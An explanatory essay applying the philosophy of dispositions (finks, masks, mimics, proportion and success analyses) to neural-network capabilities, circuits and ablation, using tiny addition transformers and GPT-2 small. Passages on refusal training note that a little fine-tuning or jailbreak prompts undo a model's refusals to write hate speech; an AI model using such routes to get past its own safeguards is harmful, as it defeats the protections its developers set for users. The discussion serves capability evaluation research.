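# Capabilities as dispositions and the categorical bases that ground them

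## Dispositions, categorical properties and circuits

A disposition is a property defined by what its bearer would do in certain conditions. Fragility, for example, is the disposition to break when struck. Philosophers contrast dispositions with categorical properties, such as shape and molecular structure, which are defined without reference to what the bearer would do. A thing normally has its dispositions because of its structure, but metaphysicians disagree about how the two are related. Some hold that a glass's fragility is the same property as its molecular structure. Others hold that fragility is a distinct property that many different structures can produce. A similar question arises in research on artificial neural networks, where researchers look for the parts of a network responsible for a given capability.

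A window pane and a crystal of table salt are both fragile, and both shatter under a hammer, but different structures make them so. The atoms in glass form a disordered network with no planes along which layers could slide, so stress concentrates at the tip of any small scratch and a crack spreads from there. Salt is an orderly lattice in which positive sodium ions alternate with negative chloride ions. A blow that shifts one layer of the lattice by one position brings like charges next to each other, and the layers push each other apart.

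Two small neural networks make a similar pair. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public leaderboard for tiny transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that add two ten-digit numbers. Entrants compete to use the fewest parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a network behaves. A script tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs of numbers and ten awkward cases, such as sums with long chains of carrying.

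A programmer listed there as alexlitz set the 36 parameters of one network by hand and described the design in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The network adds both numbers into a single quantity, without computing carries, and then writes the answer from the largest place down. At each step it scores every digit d by how close (d + ½) × p is to R, where p is the value of the current place and R is the amount still to be written, and it writes the digit that comes closest. For 58 + 67 the quantity is 125. In the hundreds place the digits 0, 1 and 2 correspond to 50, 150 and 250, so the network writes 1. That leaves 25, and in the tens place the digits 1, 2 and 3 correspond to 15, 25 and 35, so it writes 2. The final digit needs a small adjustment, because the remaining 5 is halfway between 4½ and 5½, the values for the digits 4 and 5.

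In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) trained a 57-parameter network instead of setting its parameters by hand (Claude is a language model made by Anthropic). The parameters started at random values, and a training procedure adjusted them until the network added correctly. By their account, the trained network works digit by digit on numbers written backwards, units first, and two of its internal units detect carries. To add 58 and 67, it has to turn 8 + 7 into a 5 and a carry, then 5 + 6 plus the carry into a 2 and another carry. It answered all 10,010 test sums correctly, and the leaderboard also lists the hand-set network at 100%. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent designed an adder smaller than either, with five parameters, in a single eight-minute run.

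Both networks can add, and their correct answers differ only in the order of the digits, but the networks work quite differently inside. If someone finds the parts of one network that do the adding, have they discovered what the ability to add is, or only what provides it in that network?

### Stimulus, manifestation and causal basis

The stimulus of a disposition is the condition that triggers it, and the manifestation is what the bearer then does. For solubility in water, the stimulus is contact with water and the manifestation is dissolving. Everyday words for dispositions often leave both vague. A fragile thing may crack or splinter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) adds the example of a house of cards, which collapses without any of its parts breaking. A blow, twisting or shaking may cause the damage. Philosophers therefore often use a phrase that names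 the stimulus and the manifestation instead, such as "the disposition to break when struck". "Can add" is also vague, since it doesn't specify how long the numbers may be or how often the answer must be right.

A thing can have a disposition and never manifest it. A glass that spends a century in a cupboard is fragile the whole time. So the definition refers to what the bearer *would* do. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) point out in *Dispositions and Powers* that if "fragile" meant only that a thing is never in fact struck without breaking, an iron pot that nobody ever strikes would be just as fragile as a porcelain vase.

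Something about the glass nevertheless accounts for its breaking when it is struck. Philosophers call this its causal basis, which is roughly the property of the object that, together with the stimulus, causes the manifestation. *Three theses about dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson 1982) uses a stricter definition, which becomes important when the candidate bases are circuits. Friend and Kimpton-Nye use the example of a sleeping medicine to show why a basis is needed. Calling the medicine soporific may explain why a patient dozed off, but it hardly explains why the medicine makes people drowsy, because "soporific" means little more than that it does. A better explanation cites something that chemists had to discover, such as that the medicine is an opioid. Friend and Kimpton-Nye borrow terms from functionalism to describe the difference: "soporific" picks out the causal role of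 bringing on drowsiness, and the chemical property that plays this role in a particular medicine realizes it.

### Three ways of drawing the dispositional/categorical distinction

Roundness and having two arms are clear examples of categorical properties, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has made clear what such properties have in common. Philosophers have distinguished them from dispositions in at least three ways, and the choice affects whether the identity theory, the view that a disposition is the same property as its causal basis, can be considered at all.

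On the ontological approach, dispositions and categorical properties are two kinds of property in the world. A disposition has the same causal profile in every possible world where it occurs. If negative charge is a disposition in this sense, anything negatively charged must repel other negative charges. The effects of a categorical property depend on the laws of nature, so the same property would have different effects under different laws. Some metaphysicians reserve the word "power" for dispositions in this sense and "quiddity" for categorical properties.

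Here "categorical" means "not dispositional", which rules out the identity theory by definition. The theory equates each disposition with some categorical property, so a single property would have a causal profile that both can and cannot vary, which no defender of the theory intends. Answering the ontological question also wouldn't settle whether the identity theory is true. Even if every property in nature were a power, it would remain open whether fragility is the same property as a certain arrangement of atoms.

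The semantic approach locates the difference between dispositional and categorical properties in the meanings of our words. The conditions for applying "fragile" mention breaking, whereas the conditions for applying "spherical" do not mention rolling, although spheres do roll. Two words with different meanings can stand for one thing, as "water" and "H2O" do, so on this approach fragility could still be a molecular structure. The philosopher Hugh Mellor objected that "triangular" also has implications about what would happen, since anyone who correctly counted the corners of a triangular thing would get three. Elizabeth Prior replied that this does not follow if "correctly" describes the method of counting, because in a world with strange enough laws a faultless method might always give the wrong number. A simpler reply is that a definition can have consequences for what would happen without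 mentioning them, and nobody defines a triangle by what people get when they count its corners.

A different, epistemological approach starts from perception. The shape of a glass is always visible, while its fragility seems hidden until the glass breaks. The identity theory is also consistent with this contrast, provided that the fragility only seems hidden. If people could perceive the structure when they could not perceive the fragility under any description, the two could not be one property. Some cases are awkward for this approach. An athlete's strength is visible in the shape of the arms even when the athlete isn't lifting anything. And molecular structure, a favourite example of a categorical property, is invisible without instruments, so it is about as hidden as fragility.

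The semantic approach counts a property as categorical if its definition does not mention what the bearer would do. This criterion leaves the dispute over identity open and does not depend on what people can see, so it also suits networks, whose insides nobody perceives in the ordinary sense. It is harder to tell whether a circuit meets the criterion than whether the shape of a glass does.

### Networks, circuits and ablation

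A language model takes a piece of text and scores the possible continuations. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which computes something from them and passes on the result. Parameters called weights determine what each layer computes. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they normally stay the same from one prompt to the next. The numbers the layers compute, called activations, change with every prompt.

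The layers pass information through a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory, because each layer adds to what is already there rather than overwriting it. Each layer has two main kinds of component. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then brings in a mixture of their information in those proportions. A feedforward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. In the hand-set adder, the logits are the negated distances between R and the candidates, so the nearest digit gets the highest score.

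Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what networks do by finding the causal mechanisms inside them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a common motive for the field, which is that many algorithms can solve the same task, so a model's success does not show which one it runs. The two adders illustrate this. A circuit is a part of a network, typically some heads and feedforward blocks with the connections between them, that researchers have identified as carrying out a task.

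Researchers identify circuits by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they disable a component and see what changes. If the model gets sums wrong when one head is disabled, but its other answers are as good as before, that is evidence that the head contributes to addition in particular. Researchers can disable a head by setting its output to zero, but this may put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. They can also replace the output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the head's typical contribution and removes whatever was specific to the current prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes this average separately for each position in the text. A third option is to insert the head's output from another prompt.

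The converse test ablates everything outside the proposed circuit. If the circuit alone still reproduces the behaviour, researchers call it faithful. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, warns that the result depends on the type of ablation, and that changing the type can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the choice of interventions as part of the definition of a circuit. The phrase "the circuit for addition" is therefore shorthand, since the same set of components may pass one test and fail another. Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

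Language models trained with the same recipe can also differ in the way the two adders do. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. One task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". The researchers also ran the model on a second prompt, in which Anna gives the keys and the right answer is "Tom". They then inserted the outputs of selected heads from the second prompt while the model processed the first. If the model then preferred "Tom", those heads carried the answer.

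All ten runs reached accuracies between 91% and 99%. In two of them, a single head was enough to switch the answer on more than 90% of prompts. Four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads.

### The identity theory and the higher-order view

The identity theory holds that a disposition is the same property as its causal basis. On this theory, if a circuit is the basis of a network's ability to add, whoever finds the circuit has found out what that ability is, much as chemists found out what water is. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson defend the higher-order view, which holds that a disposition is the property of having some basis or other that plays a certain causal role. On this view, finding a circuit shows only what realizes the ability in one network, and the hand-set adder and the trained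 one can share the ability without sharing a circuit.

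## Whether a model's capability is a disposition

The identity theory and the higher-order view are theories of dispositions, so they apply to a network's ability to add only if that ability is a disposition. It seems to be one, because the trained adder can add while its file sits unused on a disk, much as a glass in a cupboard is fragile. But philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what something with a disposition would do, even for glass, and the cases that make this hard have close counterparts among language models.

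### The simple conditional analysis

On the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to show manifestation M under stimulus C if and only if it would show M if C occurred. A glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck, and a network is disposed to give the right sum when given two numbers if and only if it would do so if given them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis. Anyone who gives a model a sum and treats the answer as settling whether it can add relies on something like this analysis.

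C. B. Martin built a counterexample from a dead electrical wire and a device he called an electro-fink, which makes the wire live when a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, although it is dead and so not disposed to conduct. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead at a touch, so that a wire disposed to conduct would not do so. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if its own stimulus would remove it, and they call the lack of a disposition finkish if the stimulus would supply the disposition. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a fink need not act instantly. An ordinary circuit breaker is enough if the manifestation is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone.

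Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples, can work like an electro-fink. If a testing service fine-tuned every model on thousands of worked sums before giving it an arithmetic test, a model that could not add would pass, because the testing process would create the ability. In the reverse case, the service would disable the attention heads a model uses for addition as soon as a sum arrived. The first case is not far-fetched, because testers do sometimes fine-tune a model to find out what it can do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, hold that fine-tuning, strictly speaking, produces a new model. But they accept the new model's success as indirect evidence about the old one if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training.

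A different counterexample is a fragile glass in thick packing material. It would not break if struck, but it is still fragile. Unlike a fink, the packing leaves the glass as it was and interrupts the process by which a blow would break it. Philosophers call this masking. Harding and Sharadin's example is a content filter, a separate program that blocks harmful outputs before the user sees them. If the filter worked perfectly, the system of model and filter could not produce hate speech, but the model inside it still could.

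Refusal training hides an ability in a similar way, from inside the model. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards the answers they prefer. Afterwards the model declines requests for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think the ability survives. RLHF changes the parameters little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. A little more fine-tuning undoes the refusals, and users can get round them with specially written prompts called "jailbreaks".

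Lewis credits the third kind of case, a mimic, to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam is within earshot and tears apart any dish that makes this sound, so the dish would break if struck. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case involving a language model. A user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but a model that had never learned to add would give the same answer.

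Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis against such cases. They argue that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without its packing. Since it would break in that condition, the simple analysis gives the right result for both dispositions.

In Lewis's argument against this kind of reply, a sorcerer will cast a protective spell on a certain glass the moment anything strikes it. Until then he does nothing to the glass, which is an exact duplicate of the others from its production line. If a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties and the laws of nature, this glass is as fragile as its duplicates, although it would not break if struck. The same situation arises in practice with networks, since anyone can copy a file of parameters and run only one of the copies behind a content filter. Choi and Gundersen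 would have to say that the two copies have different dispositions. That may suit someone who wants to know what a product will do for its users, but not someone who wants to know what the parameters make possible.

The duplicate argument does not help with refusal training, because a copy of a refusing model refuses too. Choi denies that a thing is fragile if it has the microstructure of fragile glass but also has an intrinsic property that would destroy this microstructure when the thing is struck. By the same reasoning, a model whose own parameters stop it from writing hate speech would not be disposed to write it. Several philosophers have criticised Choi's view, and Lewis's theory allows a glass to be both finkishly disposed to break and disposed not to break. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, describe someone who is too drunk to do a handstand but has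 not lost the general ability. Drunkenness is a state of the person, but it lies outside the mechanism that produces handstands. If refusal training likewise leaves the mechanism for writing hate speech intact, there is good reason to call it a mask. Whether it does so in a particular model is an empirical question.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis kept the conditional but added a property to it. On his reformed analysis, x is disposed at a given time to M when C if and only if x then has an intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and x kept B for long enough, C and x's having B would together cause x to M. This cause must also include every intrinsic property of x that the effect requires.

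The requirement that x keep B deals with finks. A live wire attached to the reverse device is disposed to conduct because it has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them when touched. The dead wire has no suitable B yet, so it is not disposed to conduct, whatever the device would do later. The final clause, which requires a complete cause, rules out things that have only part of a basis. Suppose adding takes two heads, and a network has one of them and would gain the other through fine-tuning during the test. The existing head would help cause the right answers, but the network cannot yet add.

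B must be intrinsic because of cases like Willie's. Willie is weak and peaceful, but his enormous brother attacks anyone who bothers him. People who bother Willie get hurt, but Lewis attributes the dangerous disposition to the brother. A language model that passes every sum to a calculator program is in Willie's position, provided that the calculator does not count as part of the model.

Lewis rejects asking what x would do if all its intrinsic properties stayed the same, because a glass that kept its entire intrinsic character during a blow would not bend, vibrate or crack, and so could not break. Likewise, a network could compute nothing if someone froze its activations, because they have to change with the prompt. The property that a network must keep while it works out a sum therefore lies in its weights and the way its components connect.

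Lewis's analysis includes an intrinsic basis in the definition of a disposition. By this definition, a network disposed to add has some intrinsic property that would, together with the input, cause it to produce correct sums. Researchers can still discover which property this is. Lewis's analysis states only the conditions under which a thing has a disposition, so it leaves open whether the disposition is the basis or the property of having one.

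The analysis still has trouble with masks and mimics. The packed glass would keep its molecular structure when struck but would not break. The styrofoam dish would keep the structure that gives it its sound, and this structure would help cause its destruction. Lewis handles masks by describing the stimulus more fully, so that a poison is something disposed to kill if swallowed *without its antidote*. He handles mimics by requiring that fragile things break by a direct and standard process.

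The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension in Lewis's treatment of masks. His argument from the sorcerer's glass relied on dispositions being intrinsic, but they are not intrinsic if the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck and an unpacked duplicate is. Busck Gundersen (2017) assesses a range of defences and concludes that none saves Lewis's analysis from both problems. The model that outputs 57 on instruction poses a similar problem. Whatever enables it to follow instructions is an intrinsic property that, together with the prompt, causes the right answer to 23 + 34.

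### Proportions and possibilities

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that conditional analyses face problems even if they avoid finks and masks. One of their examples is a very sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. It shatters if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. A definition of fragility that specified just that kind of fall would wrongly count the block as fragile. In the reverse case, a crystal glass would survive one peculiar kind of fall but break in any other. Conditionals are also either true or false, whereas one thing can be more fragile than another.

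On Manley and Wasserman's proportion analysis, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for the stimulus to occur, and the context determines what proportion is suitable. Suppose, for example, that C is a request to add two whole numbers between 10 and 99. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of such numbers. If each request can come in four forms (with a plus sign, with the phrase "the sum of", with the numbers spelled out, or in Roman numerals), there are 32,400 prompts. Three imaginary models might do as follows:

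| Model | Prompts it answers correctly | Correct prompts | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all except those in Roman numerals | 24,300 | 75% |
| B | only those that ask for 23 + 34 | 4 | 0.01% |
| C | all except those that ask for 23 + 34 | 32,396 | 99.99% |

If a tester asked only for 23 + 34, model B would pass and model C would fail. The proportions put the models in a more sensible order, but they depend on the tester's judgement about how to weight the prompts. If only one real request in a hundred used Roman numerals, a tester who weighted the prompts by how often they occur would give model A 99% instead of 75%.

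The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the need for weights as one objection. Another is that a glass can be struck in infinitely many ways, and proportions of infinite sets are hard to define. This second objection is less serious for language models, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length can receive only finitely many prompts, although their number is enormous.

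Chance raises a subtler problem. Language models often choose each token partly at random, so suppose that a fourth model, D, has a 99% chance of answering each of the 32,400 prompts correctly. On the standard theory of such conditionals, "D would answer correctly" is true only if D answers correctly in *all* the relevant possible situations most like the actual one. For every prompt, D answers incorrectly in some of these situations, so it would count as succeeding in none of the 32,400 cases. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter raises this problem with a plate that has a 99% chance of breaking whenever someone drops it. Her solution is to define the cases so finely that each includes its outcome. Each possible run of D then counts separately, and D succeeds in about 99% of them. Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably", but Vetter notes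 that the context must then fix two thresholds, one for how probable success must be in a case and one for how many such cases there must be.

The proportion analysis handles a content filter well, because most possible requests for hate speech reach the model without passing through a filter. Refusal training, however, affects the model in every case. If the model refuses nearly all such requests, the analysis correctly implies that it is not disposed to write hate speech when asked. But the model may still be able to write it, so a capability cannot simply be the disposition to do something on request.

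In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter proposes that a disposition is defined by its manifestation alone, without a stimulus, and that to have it is, roughly, to be able to manifest it. A fragile vase is one that *can easily* break. The word "easily" is needed because steel bridges can break too, and it allows for degrees of fragility. Vetter points out that dictionaries define "soluble" and "transmissible" with the phrase "capable of being" and do not mention a conditional. To assess what is possible for a thing, one holds its intrinsic make-up fixed and lets its surroundings vary. This approach treats dispositions and abilities alike, since "She can play the piano" also states a possibility that depends on what she is like.

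For a language model, the make-up to hold fixed would be its parameters, so a model that refuses to write hate speech can still write it if a jailbreak could make it do so. But bare possibility is too weak a requirement. Harding and Sharadin describe UNIFORM, a program that ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. It could produce any text that a language model could. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that included "57", it would begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the correct answer about once in 50,000 attempts. The word "easily" excludes UNIFORM, but not a model that outputs 57 because a user told it to, since that model gives the right answer very easily.

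### Success when a model tries

Harding and Sharadin begin by setting three requirements for an account of capabilities. They illustrate the requirements with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Under the reliability requirement, more reliable success should count as stronger evidence of a capability. If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky. How reliable a model must be depends on the capability, and even one success at producing hate speech may be cause for concern.

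The distinction between competence and performance allows that a person or a model can fail at a task and still have the ability to do it. Kevin does not lose his skill when someone dims the lights, and a model does not lose a capability when a tester words a prompt badly. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt's wording as a background condition, along with things like the method for choosing tokens from the model's scores. Researchers have often improved a model's test results by changing these conditions without changing its parameters, for instance by asking it to reason step by step before it answers.

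Their third requirement, non-coincidence, is that an account should explain why accidental success is not evidence of a capability. Kevin might label every vase correctly because he has memorised these particular vases, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. Language models can succeed in both ways. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect. They also cite tests of BERT, an earlier language model, on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT did well largely because it used shortcuts, such as answering that a sentence follows if it shares enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed, its performance fell.

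Boylan, in *Abilities and Success*, describes two conflicting intuitions about ability. After someone has surfed a wave, it is hard to deny that they were able to. Beforehand, though, "I can surf that wave" seems to claim that the speaker controls the result, and a fluke would not show that. Harding and Sharadin think that only this more demanding sense is of interest when people evaluate models, since in the other sense UNIFORM can do almost anything.

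Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. The proposal adapts an old analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of an output is that it is directed at doing X. They do not assume that language models have intentions. They test for trying by changing the input. An output is directed at X if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and otherwise stays the same.

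When a model is asked only "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If both hold, the model is trying to add. Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. Changing 23 to 24 then makes no difference, so the model is not trying to add. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a user who asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before posing the sum, and a model that happens to reply 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" may well produce a different number, although the sum is the same. In both of these cases, a description other than "adding" better predicts the model's answers.

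The tester has to choose the changes carefully. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes both numbers, but a model that adds should still answer 57. Harding and Sharadin admit that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant. The two small adders accept only pairs of numbers in a fixed format, so a tester can't reword the problem but could swap the two numbers.

To find out whether a model can do X, a tester runs it on many examples under several sets of background conditions and discards the outputs where the model wasn't trying to do X. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. A model that tries to add but gets most sums wrong fails the test. If the tester has to discard nearly all the outputs, the few that remain are weak evidence of whether the model can do X.

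This procedure handles refusal training better than the proportion analysis does. Harding and Sharadin suggest that RLHF makes a model much less likely to try to produce hate speech but usually leaves it just as likely to succeed if it tries. They apply the same distinction to prompting. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps get the model to try the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it tries.

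Harding and Sharadin accept that the test is limited because it uses only behavioural evidence. It cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, and any finite set of outputs has more than one possible explanation. They conclude that testers may sometimes have to look inside a model to determine what its outputs are directed at. If so, research on circuits may help determine whether a model has a capability, as well as explain how the capability works.

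### Capabilities and propensities

How often a model tries to do something is a separate matter from whether it can. Researchers who evaluate AI systems increasingly use the word "propensity" for what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They start from a standard model of test results, in which the probability of success at a task is

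σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a determines how sharply the probability rises with θ. The probability always increases as θ increases, and it is one half when θ equals b. With a = 1, the probability is about 88% when θ is two units above b and 12% when θ is two units below.

With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and make the probability of success proportional to

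σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

The result is a curve that peaks midway between the limits. They scale it so that the peak is 1, and they make the sides steeper when the limits are close together. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that there can never be too much of the property, the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

One of their examples is a system that likes red and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red may lead it to choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. A system that fails may still be able to compare the two amounts.

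The researchers used prompts to push models from six families towards either extreme of four propensities: preferring red or blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Their estimates from one set of tasks predicted how the models behaved on others, and capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), Romero, Li and colleagues extend the method to 28 propensities, including altruism, conformity and the need for power. The limits for each task are still rough. One language model wrote the tasks to fit particular limits on a seven-point scale, and another judged the limits without seeing the intended ones. The intended and judged limits matched exactly on 30.5% of the tasks and were within one point of each other at both ends on 83.2%.

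A propensity is also a disposition in the philosophers' sense. For example, risk aversion is a disposition to choose the safer option when a gamble is available. If Harding and Sharadin are right, a capability differs from a propensity in its stimulus, which is an input on which the model tries to do the task, and in its manifestation, which is success. A model trained to refuse can then have hardly any disposition to try to write hate speech, but a strong disposition to succeed if it tries.

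### Are abilities dispositions at all?

The philosophers Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin defend a similar view of human abilities. Roughly, a person is able to do something if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try. Vihvelin's version replaces the stimulus in Lewis's reformed analysis with trying. The view's main advantage is that it explains failures. A good golfer can miss an easy putt because of a sudden gust of wind and still have the ability to make it, just as a glass can stay unbroken because of its packing and still be fragile.

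Not every disposition is an ability; Vetter and Jaster give the example of the disposition to miss one's first deadlines. The more serious objections concern trying. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter points out that people exercise many abilities without trying or intending to, as when they scratch their noses while thinking about something else, or when a cyclist makes dozens of small corrections to stay upright. Some abilities, such as the ability to play absent-mindedly with one's jewellery, cannot be exercised by trying.

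These examples do little to undermine Harding and Sharadin's account, because it does not require an intention. The cyclist's corrections vary with the lean of the bicycle and not with the colour of the road signs, so they count as directed at keeping balance under Harding and Sharadin's test. A language model's outputs can pass the same test whether or not the model has anything like a will.

Other philosophers base abilities on success. Ernest Sosa and John Greco treat an ability as a disposition to succeed in what one does, and Jaster (2020) develops a "success view" in *Agents' Abilities*. Vetter argues that the dispositional version also meets serious counterexamples. In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter argue that most existing accounts ask only whether an agent would succeed in various possible situations and neglect *how* agents exercise their abilities. They hold that abilities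 are adaptive in a way that mere dispositions and tendencies are not. By that standard, the hand-set adder might have only a disposition to produce sums, because it carries out one fixed procedure on any pair of numbers. But people also say that an enzyme is able to digest a protein, and the capabilities that researchers attribute to networks need not involve more agency than that.

One objection does carry over to language models. Vetter and Jaster discuss Betty, who is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. If she tried to raise it, she would succeed, because she could try only if she were awake. That conditional is true, but Betty seems to lack the ability. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition whose stimulus cannot occur, so Betty has no disposition to raise her arm when she tries. But then salt would stop being soluble once sealed in an unbreakable container. Vihvelin replies that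 in some contexts it is correct to say that Betty can raise her arm but cannot try to, while in others "ability" covers a bundle of dispositions, including those involved in deciding to act. Vetter and Jaster answer that a coma could leave the mechanisms behind all these dispositions intact and still prevent anything from triggering them. They conclude that a disposition requires only that the mechanism be in place, while an ability, in at least one important sense, also requires that the agent be able to start the action.

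A language model would be in Betty's position if refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin are inclined to say that this training would have removed the ability, even if the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest that the account could be amended so that a model can do X only if some action is available to it such that it would do X if it tried that action. They measure an action's availability by the probability the model gives to the outputs that would carry it out. A model that gave negligible probability to every such output would then lack the capability. But the weights that used to produce hate speech might still be there, and a researcher who found them would have found the basis of a disposition the model still had.

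## When a circuit counts as the causal basis of a capability

A circuit is part of a larger network and does nothing without the rest of it. A causal basis is roughly the property that, together with the stimulus, causes the manifestation. This definition does not specify how much of the network a basis must include, so researchers who say that a circuit gives a model a capability need a stricter one.

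### Sure-fire and probabilistic dispositions

In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson distinguish sure-fire dispositions, which manifest whenever the stimulus occurs, from probabilistic ones, which manifest with a certain chance. The basis of a sure-fire disposition is the property or combination of properties that, together with the stimulus, is "a causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. The basis of a probabilistic disposition is causally sufficient for the relevant *chance* of the manifestation. For Vetter's plate, the basis is whatever makes the chance of breaking 99%, and the plate has this basis even when it survives a fall.

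According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a property is sufficient in this sense only if the laws of nature guarantee that anything with the property will show the manifestation when it undergoes the stimulus. An "operative" property must also help bring the manifestation about. *Finkish Dispositions* shows why this matters, using the property of being either unstruck or breaking. A glass that has this property while someone strikes it must be breaking as a matter of logic, but the property does not make it break.

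Both parts of the definition apply to language models. If the program that runs a model always outputs the token with the highest logit, the same prompt gets the same answer every time, so a model that answers "57" has a sure-fire disposition to do so. The program can instead turn the logits into probabilities and pick a token at random according to those probabilities. Each token's probability is usually proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the token's logit and T, the temperature, is a number that the user or developer sets. If one token's logit is 3.56 higher than another's, it is about 35 times as likely to come next when T = 1, but only about 6 times as likely when T = 2. The weights and the prompt determine the logits but not the temperature, so they are sufficient for a particular chance of the right answer only at a given temperature.

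Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that every disposition has a basis. In a deterministic world, it is already settled whether an object would break if someone knocked it. A fragile object would break, so something must be causally sufficient for the breaking. They hold that irreducibly probabilistic dispositions need bases too. Some philosophers think electrons are an exception, because an electron seems to have no parts whose arrangement could explain why it repels other electrons. Networks are an easier case, since anyone can calculate a network's logits from its weights and the prompt.

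### Why the whole network is an uninformative basis

This also makes it too easy to find a basis. All the weights of a network, together with the way its components connect, are sufficient for the logits given the prompt. They are also causally operative, because the computer uses them to calculate the logits. So they meet the definition for every capability the network has. But every network that can add can do so because of its weights, even if two heads do all the adding, so citing all the weights explains little. A chemist would explain equally little by attributing the fragility of a red glass to its entire physical make-up, including the pigment.

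Sufficiency alone cannot exclude the pigment, because a sufficient condition remains sufficient when something is added to it. Someone who claims that a circuit is the basis of a capability therefore needs evidence that the model keeps the capability when the rest of the network loses its information about the task, and loses the capability when the circuit loses that information. Ablation can test both claims, though the results for the best-known circuit don't fit the definition neatly.

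### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Completing the sentence "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to" is an example of a task called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit behind it in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and is tiny by current standards, but the circuit is still a reference case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task partly because the earlier work on its circuit is available for comparison.

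Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. But the right name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also gave some probability to other words. The model therefore has a nearly sure-fire disposition to rank "Anna" above "Tom", but only a probabilistic disposition to write "Anna" when it samples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy with its own prompts and scoring.

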